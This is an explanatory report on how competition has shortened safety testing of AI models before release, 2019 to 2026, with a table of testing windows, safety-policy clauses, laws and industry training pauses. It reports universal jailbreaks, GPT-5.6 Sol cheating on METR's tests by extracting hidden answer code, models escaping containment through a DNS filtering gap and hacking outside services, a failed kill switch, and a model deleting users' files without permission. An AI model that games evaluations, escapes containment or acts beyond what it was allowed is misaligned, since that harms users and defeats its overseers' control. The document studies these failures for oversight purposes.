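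ICLR's limits were already in force when it received its 60,000 submissions. It planned to reject papers over the quota at random, so reviewers may read fewer than that. At the 2026 acceptance rate of 27 per cent, ICLR would reject more than 43,000 of the papers, and most of them would need reviewing again at another venue.

Each limit also applies separately, so one person could have sent 20 papers to ICLR in September, 20 to ACL Rolling Review in October and 25 to CVPR in November without breaking any of their rules. ArXiv's cap allows the same person to post 24 papers a year. Very few researchers write that many, so the limits don't change how much time most authors have per paper.

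For the few authors who reach a limit, the effect depends on how they use the time it frees. Someone with 60 working days could spend 12 days on each of five papers, or 30 on each of two, but might equally write the other three for a different conference. The strongest argument for a low limit is that it makes each submission valuable. An author who can send only five papers to STOC has a reason to choose the five that will hold up to scrutiny and to finish them properly.

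Requirements that add work to every paper may do more than a cap, since they affect people who submit one paper as well as those who submit 20. If a review takes four hours, requiring three reviews per submission adds 12 hours of work. That is little compared with six months of experiments, but a lot for a paper that an AI agent produced overnight. In Tiokhin and colleagues' simulations, longer preparation for each study made small, quick studies less attractive, and requiring reviews or a video should work similarly. Such requirements fall hardest on quick papers, including a few good ones.

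None of these rules removes the fear of being scooped, which AI may well increase by helping rivals finish sooner. In the invented example of a winner-takes-all race, the researcher originally published after 6.1 months, at a quality of 0.45. If AI makes her rival twice as fast but doesn't speed up her own checking, she publishes after 3.7 months and quality falls to 0.31. If AI also doubles the rate at which she can improve her work, she publishes after 3.2 months, at a quality of 0.48, slightly better than the original.

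Researchers can spend less time on each paper without checking it less if AI speeds up the checking as much as the writing. Rerunning code and looking for gaps in a proof have become much faster, but growing a crystal or following patients for a year has not. In fields that depend on such slow work, a rival who writes faster leaves everyone else with less time for experiments and follow-up.

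## Testing time before AI model releases, 2019 to 2026

Companies that build AI models can produce a new version within weeks, but some of the tests for whether it is dangerous are no faster than before. The company usually decides when to release the model, which outsiders may test it first, and for how long.

Public information on how long AI models were tested before release is incomplete. Companies disclose some testing times in *system cards*, their published reports on a model's risks and tests. Outside testers disclose others, and several of the best-known figures come from employees who spoke to journalists anonymously.

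### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several plausible paragraphs. It published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. During this "staged release", OpenAI watched for misuse and let outside researchers study the larger versions. It reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

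The delay had already become less effective in August 2019, when two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2, so it lost little by waiting nine months, whereas a company with paying customers would have lost much more.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of work to make the model safer. More than 50 outside experts took part. In the system card, OpenAI gave the danger of a race between developers as one reason for taking so long. It had also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up that race. They predicted that waiting another six months would help, but OpenAI released the model without that extra delay.

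GPT-4's six-month figure, which critics of later releases often use as a benchmark, covers much more than outside testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's list of published testing windows, shows that OpenAI began recruiting experts about seven months before GPT-4's release but never stated how long they had access. The testers included a group at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. The group could not *fine-tune* GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task) and never tested the version that OpenAI released.

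### The rush after ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, while OpenAI was still testing GPT-4. Google's management declared a "code red", according to The New York Times, and in February 2023 Google and Microsoft announced rival chatbots a day apart. Microsoft's chatbot, part of its Bing search engine, insulted and threatened some users in long conversations. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. It later confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4. Bing's users therefore had access to the model five weeks before its official release, which left less time to test it first.

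The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google reviewers had recommended against releasing the chatbot Bard because they thought it would make inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, changed their assessment before senior managers saw it. Gennai said the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added some risks to the assessment.

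Anthropic took longer. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, partly because it did not want to push the field forward. It began offering Claude to customers in 2023. By its own account, it did so partly because competitors had narrowed the gap between Claude and the best public models, which weakened that concern.

The next dispute concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team confirmed that the team had finished the tests, but said the compressed schedule was not the best way to do them. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that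 the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

OpenAI's system card describes a much longer period of testing. Outside experts had access to successive versions of GPT-4o from early March, about two and a half months before the launch, although nobody has published how long any one expert had. Both accounts can be true because they describe different tests. The experts were *red-teaming*, or trying to make the model misbehave, while the reported week was for OpenAI's own formal tests of whether the model crossed its danger thresholds. A company can start red-teaming early, but it has to run the formal tests on something close to the finished model, so they lose the most time when the model is late.

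### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. Eight people familiar with the matter also described fewer resources and less thorough work to the newspaper, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Sources blamed the wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

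The sources also complained that OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for dangerous uses, such as designing biological weapons, but had done so only for older and weaker models. A former technical employee criticised the company for testing *checkpoints*, which are versions saved during training, and then releasing a later version.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that nobody had set a standard for fine-tuning tests, that it published its methods, and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the critics quoted by name, pointed out that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

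Eight agreeing sources are reasonable evidence that people inside and around OpenAI felt rushed. They are weaker evidence about any particular test, because readers cannot tell which tests the sources worked on or whether other teams had longer. OpenAI released o3, the model in question, five days later. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR then wrote that it had tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini in "a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software, and that it would expect better results from more effort. METR put the time at three weeks and OpenAI's system card put it at 15 days. The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days. METR therefore had more than a few days, but far less than six months.

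### The disclosed windows

The table includes statements from companies, testers and anonymous employees. Most entries come from a list by miclchen, who compiled it largely with an AI model and advises readers to check it against the original sources. The biosecurity group SecureBio gives the same dates for GPT-5.5 in its own report, and METR confirms that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release. AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour.

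| Model and release | Window | Tester | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About 6 months in all | OpenAI and invited experts | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates | Invited experts | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 1 week | OpenAI staff | Anonymous employees |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 6 days | METR | METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days | METR | OpenAI |
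| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | About 1 week | METR | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | "Days" | OpenAI staff and outside groups | Anonymous sources |
| o3, April 2025 | 3 weeks | METR | METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 weeks of testing | METR | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 1 week or less | AISI and Apollo Research | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 weeks | METR | METR |
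| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days | AISI | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days | AISI | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days | SecureBio | SecureBio |

Testing time rose in some of these cases and fell in others. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with o3 and GPT-5 in 2025, so its testing time increased around the time the Financial Times reported cuts. AISI's access to Anthropic's models fell most clearly, from about a week to three working days within five months, but that covers only three releases.

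The European Union's code of practice for AI companies treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests of serious risks. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 working days before the model's release on 7 August, and delivered its first results on the seventeenth working day. No other stated period of access for a single outside group was as long.

The list includes only voluntarily disclosed windows, and its only entry from Google is a vague "number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Companies may be more willing to publish a long window than a short one. Some testers get no window. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before launching it for approved partners on 1 September 2026, although similar American organisations did have access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

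The length of access also overstates the amount of testing. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, but its three expert biologists spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model by hand, or roughly one working day each. The group also ran automated tests but did not systematically check whether a determined user could bypass the safeguards.

### What a short window leaves out

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with one to three weeks can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They seldom have time to design new tests, build software that helps the model show its full ability, or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. As a result, they may miss a dangerous ability because the model had the wrong tools, or overstate one because they had no time to repeat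 a test the model passed by luck.

METR concluded that o1-preview had not outperformed the best public model it had tested, but could not confidently say how capable o1-preview might be. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. Readers could easily mistake the lack of an assessment for a reassuring result.

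#### Fine-tuning and human trials

To find out what a model could do after fine-tuning, testers must collect expert examples of the dangerous task, train a version of the model on them, test it, and usually try again with better examples. This is slow and expensive, but a model that fails an ordinary test may only have learned to refuse, and further training can remove the refusal. For this reason, OpenAI promised in its original 2023 safety policy to test fine-tuned versions of its models.

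OpenAI did carry out such tests in 2025 on gpt-oss, because it planned to publish the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which would let anyone fine-tune it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review lasting several weeks, in which outsiders examined the company's methods and persuaded it to change some of them. They did not repeat the tests, because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment. This is evidence that OpenAI could still test slowly when a release was irreversible, but it does not resolve the complaint about o1 and o3-mini, whose weights were not published.

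Testing whether a model helps a novice plan a biological attack also takes time, because researchers need to recruit volunteers, randomly give half of them access to the model, and have experts grade everyone's answers. OpenAI published one such trial, with 100 participants, in January 2024. Participants who could use GPT-4 and the internet scored slightly higher than those who could use only the internet, but the differences were not statistically significant. By then GPT-4 had been on sale for ten months. A larger trial might have given a clearer answer, but it would have taken longer.

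#### Repairs, and the version that users get

In April 2026, AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a *universal jailbreak* for GPT-5.5, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards for a whole range of harmful requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that outside testers it had chosen had confirmed the repair. But AISI could not properly test the final safeguards before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is slightly too strong, since the outside testers had also checked the repair, although OpenAI reported their results itself.

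Earlier test results also may not fully apply to a model after it is repaired. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 about two weeks before the release, with some filters switched off. This was a sensible way to measure the model's underlying abilities, but it could not show how well the finished product would refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also treated most of its GPT-5.5 safety results as valid for GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the same model with a setting that uses more computing power for each answer. It ran separate tests only where it thought the difference might matter. This saves time and is often reasonable, but it depends on knowing in advance which differences matter.

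A longer testing window doesn't solve the problem by itself. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may keep changing a model during 20 days of testing, so testers who start early may end up evaluating a different version from the one released. The company has to finish the model and leave it unchanged while others test it, and each day of testing delays the release.

#### Results that need interpreting

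METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer of 2026, along with a version without the usual restrictions. It tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

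METR's estimate was about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. When METR discarded those attempts, it got 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR (2026) did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but it still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test results that OpenAI had shared.

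METR found it mildly reassuring that it and OpenAI had noticed the cheating, since they might have noticed worse tendencies in the same way. It worried more that later models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to avoid detection. METR argued that outsiders cannot rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests of any length, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. It also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review its report and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, but said the review had not changed any of its conclusions.

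### The case for shorter tests and earlier release

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for automation, because automated tests can run enough conversations to find rare failures. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in 10,000. A team that tries 1,000 conversations by hand has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour, while a program that runs 30,000 overnight has a 95 per cent chance. In its revised safety policy of April 2025, OpenAI said it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases and would continue to use experts for deeper studies. By July 2026 it also had GPT-Red, an AI model trained to find jailbreaks in other models.

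Automation works best for faults that people already know how to recognise. It would not have settled whether METR should count a clever exploit as success or failure, and it does not shorten trials with human volunteers. OpenAI had described its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 as more intensive than for any earlier release, but AISI found universal jailbreaks "within hours", according to Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. This suggests that testers' skill and independence can matter as much as the number of days they get.

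Another argument for moving faster is that users do things testers never think of. Microsoft defended Bing this way in 2023, saying it had not foreseen such long conversations and could not develop the product in the laboratory alone. A limited release is a compromise that lets a company learn from real use while controlling who has access. Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 early. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, at the US government's request, and continued testing it for about two weeks before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI also said, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, that broad access has safety benefits because people who defend computer systems can use the model to find weaknesses before attackers do.

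Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted it because a jailbreak had exposed its ability to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic repaired the fault and restored access on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. thezvi writes that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to fix some code. Release exposed the weakness within three days, but because the request was so ordinary, it seems that longer or more imaginative testing could have found it first.

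Even a careful preview misses some faults. After GPT-5.6 became public, several users reported that it had deleted their files without permission. An OpenAI employee said such incidents were very rare and resulted from unsafe settings. Trusted partners are probably more likely than the public to use safe settings, so they may be less likely to discover a fault like this.

A company can safely learn more from releasing a model if it can withdraw the model. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it could not have withdrawn GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. Even so, withdrawing a model doesn't undo attacks already carried out with its help.

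### Rivals in the companies' safety policies

Companies' safety rules include provisions about competitors. These provisions concern safeguards, such as filters and security measures, more than the length of testing, but a company that is allowed to lower its safeguards also has less to check before release.

OpenAI added its clause in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report. The clause lets OpenAI reduce its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. o3 and o4-mini were the first models OpenAI released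 under this version.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve less once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, strict filters on OpenAI's model mainly inconvenience its honest customers. The conditions also prevent OpenAI from simply matching the most careless company. But OpenAI itself decides whether they are met, and it has to decide while it is losing business to the rival.

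The clause could also let one careless company lower standards across the industry. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, two careful companies each score 8, and a third releases a dangerous model with a score of 3. Both careful companies could then drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. Whether they did would depend almost entirely on how strictly they judged the effect on overall risk.

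Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in response to rivals only in an extreme emergency. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind warned in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies took similar ones.

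In February 2026 Anthropic made this reasoning central to its policy. Under earlier versions, it had committed to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Time, Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

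Anthropic's revision is the clearest written evidence that competition affects what a company will promise. It loosened some commitments and added others, including regular public reports on risk. But a company that will delay only when it is ahead has to judge whether it is, and when several companies release similar models within weeks of one another, each can reasonably believe that it is not ahead.

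### Why companies hurry

When the Financial Times published its report, OpenAI had just raised $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Investors who pay those prices expect a steady supply of better models, and customers can move to a rival or to a cheaper model with public weights.

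OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April 2026, GPT-5.6 about eleven weeks later, on 9 July, and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after that, on 3 September. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 and Meta introduced Muse Spark 1.1 in the same week as GPT-5.6's full release. A company that released a model every eight weeks and tested each for six months would have about three in testing at once. Even 20 working days of testing would take up half the time between releases.

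Companies sometimes have financial reasons to take more time before a release. Mills also reports the view that companies will be careful because courts may hold them liable for unsafe products, and a company about to sell shares has particular reason to avoid a public failure. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Liability probably works better against faults that are easy to trace to one model than against harm that appears slowly or has several causes.

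### Separating competition from other causes

It is hard to tell how much of the reduction in testing time since GPT-4 is due to competition. Hill and Stein could estimate the effect of rivalry on protein structures because they had thousands of dated projects, objective scores for quality, and a group of laboratories that cared less about being first. AI releases have no equivalent of these. Only a few companies build frontier models, and all of them compete.

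Several other things changed along with competition. Automated tests improved, testers could reuse methods from earlier models, and companies began to release smaller updates more often. A minor update may need less testing than GPT-4 did, so a shorter testing period does not necessarily mean that a company tested it inadequately. More capable models need more testing, however, and if companies lengthened testing periods in response, this would hide some of the effect of competition.

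A fairer comparison would be between similar models from one company, to see whether those launched just before a rival's announcement got less testing. The timing of GPT-4o is suggestive, but the table has little more than a dozen testing windows, mostly from two companies, and a single unusual launch could change the result. Researchers would need to know when each tester received access, when the company finished the model and when it set the launch date. The last of these matters most, because it would show whether the tests determined the launch date or had to fit a date already set.

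### When competition delays publication

Competition makes companies release models sooner, but it can also make them delay publishing research. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, design and training data, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean, then head of AI research at Google, told staff they could publish their work only after Google had turned it into products.

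In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it even harder to publish research. Seven current and former researchers told the paper about a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and an approval process in which researchers had to convince several members of staff. One said they could not imagine the company publishing its transformer papers today. Those papers, from 2017, introduced the design behind most current language models, including those of Google's competitors.

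Some researchers also said DeepMind had blocked papers that might embarrass it, including one that showed its model Gemini comparing poorly with rivals. Another paper described weaknesses in ChatGPT, and DeepMind reportedly feared it would look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocked work on security weaknesses and said it had a policy of disclosing them responsibly. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

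The priority rule discourages this kind of secrecy in universities, but a company can profit from a finding without publishing it. Its researchers may still need publications to get their next job, and one told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a career killer.

The reported purpose of DeepMind's six-month embargo was to protect its lead. The embargo also gives a team more time to repeat experiments, but until it ends, nobody outside the company can check the result or learn from a finding that a rival's model has a dangerous weakness.

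## Pauses and rules to give testers more time, 2023 to 2026

A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so many people have proposed that all the companies slow down together. The best-known appeal is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. It is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

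The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

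No major laboratory paused, and no government forced one to. The request was also hard to apply because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size secret, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a rival's next model would be more powerful than GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter, and it was far behind its rivals. The computer scientist Andrew Ng thought a pause would hold back useful work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, declined to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

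Companies were more willing to promise to stop under certain conditions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company chose for itself. Some later loosened their policies because of competition.

### Disclosure rules and time to test

Most of the laws passed since then require companies to describe their testing but do not specify how long it should last. The European Union comes closest to doing so. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply.

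The code's 20 working days are a benchmark for how long an evaluation team needs, but they do not entitle outside testers to that much access. The code separately expects companies to bring in independent evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. From August 2026, under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

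Signing the code does not guarantee any particular outside group 20 days with a model. Anthropic had signed it when it gave Britain's AI Security Institute three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That doesn't prove a breach, because Anthropic's own tests may have lasted much longer and enforcement had not begun.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A company that gave outsiders three days with a model would comply if it described their involvement truthfully.

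New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have forced a company to keep testing until it had evidence of safety. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, although it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

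Disclosure can still lengthen testing indirectly, because publishing a short testing period looks bad, and customers or courts may later ask about it. This effect is probably weak while rivals' testing periods are equally short.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines concern who checks a company and do not ensure that it tests for long enough.

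Three proposals from members of Congress go further, but none is law yet. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

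Of these ideas, requiring approval before release would do the most to secure testing time. A company could not set a launch date and then fit the tests in before it, because the date would depend on when the regulator was satisfied. The company would then have a reason to pressure the regulator, as it now pressures its own testers. The bills may also take effect late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and a company that released a model every eight weeks would release nine more in that time.

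### The slowdowns of 2026

While legislators debated, two companies slowed down on their own.

| Company and date | Reason | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | An attack by its AI agents, and signs that its next model had dangerous hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold |
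| OpenAI, from 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident; time for security and alignment work | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least 6 weeks, from November to January |

*Pretraining* is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. In *reinforcement learning*, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards its successes. These tasks often involve running code or using other tools, so a model can do damage long before anyone releases it.

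In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking in its safety policy. It announced the first halt in training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and said it had used the two weeks to secure its research systems, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring.

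Immediately after the attack, OpenAI also paused the use of frontier models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. In mid-August, many Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting for more secure systems.

The new monitoring will be a greater burden on OpenAI in the long run than the two weeks were, because it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This smaller pause depends on evidence from the model's behaviour, and nobody has to make a public announcement first.

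OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Altman had said new models were still coming soon and that the halt would affect later ones. The halt therefore gave engineers more time to secure the training process, but it does not show that anyone had longer to test the finished Astra.

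On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address directory, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A kill switch also failed, according to the headline. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) concluded that the security upgrades made after the July attack had not been enough.

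This time OpenAI halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Later that month, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The first halt lasted two weeks and the second 11 days, but neither was long enough to find every problem.

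On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was putting off the pretraining of its next models from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. Its main purposes were to protect the models' weights from theft and to improve their *alignment*, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

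Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead. The delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because its staff can keep preparing the training run while they wait.

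This delays the start of work on the next model, though some reports described it as a pause in releasing that model. A company that begins training six weeks late could still give outsiders only three days with the finished model. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its *classifiers*, programs that detect attempts at misuse, and some launches have slipped as a result, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

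Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This may matter more than the six-week delay, because it changes how much checking gets done in every later month. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened that day. This suggests that investors did not treat the delay as a disaster, though a single morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company listed less than two weeks earlier.

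### Amodei's principles and the 14-day rule

Amodei's position changed during 2026. In an essay that summer, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Anthropic had earlier proposed a federal law consisting largely of reporting and inspection, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, and the government could block risky models. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators.

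By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to advance capabilities more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", partly because AI had been improving extremely fast since the summer. He proposed placing evaluators inside companies, having democratic governments and industry set the pace together, and seeking a safety agreement with China while keeping controls on chip exports.

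Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
4. A speed limit would prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better models without human guidance.
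5. The law would provide a way to pace the frontier as a whole.

With a testing window, an evaluator may have to start from nothing when the finished model arrives. The third principle addresses this by having evaluators work inside the company, where they can watch a model develop for months. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators this way, and Amodei says the White House Accord encourages other companies to do something similar.

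For the fourth, Amodei suggested that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at improving future models. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow.

A waiting period has little effect while models take months to build, but it becomes a strict limit if AI makes research much faster. The table shows how many new models a company could build in a year if it used each model to build the next and all progress stopped during the wait.

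| Time to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 6.5 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 week | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

However fast its research became, the company could build at most 26 models a year with a 14-day wait and at most four with a 90-day wait. The table exaggerates the effect of the 14-day rule at today's speeds, because staff can continue their research with the previous model while they wait for permission to use the new one.

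The rule depends on Anthropic's judgement of which models advance the frontier. A company could avoid it by making many improvements that each seem too small to count, or by classifying some research as safety work. Embedded evaluators could notice either tactic, which is one reason to adopt the third and fourth principles together.

The wait could also help testers, since it prevents a new model from influencing its successors before anyone has examined it. But a 14-day wait includes only ten working days, half the European benchmark, while a 60-day wait includes about 43. The rule also restricts only one use of the model. It does not itself give testers access or stop Anthropic from selling the model during the wait.

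### Calls to slow down from inside the laboratories

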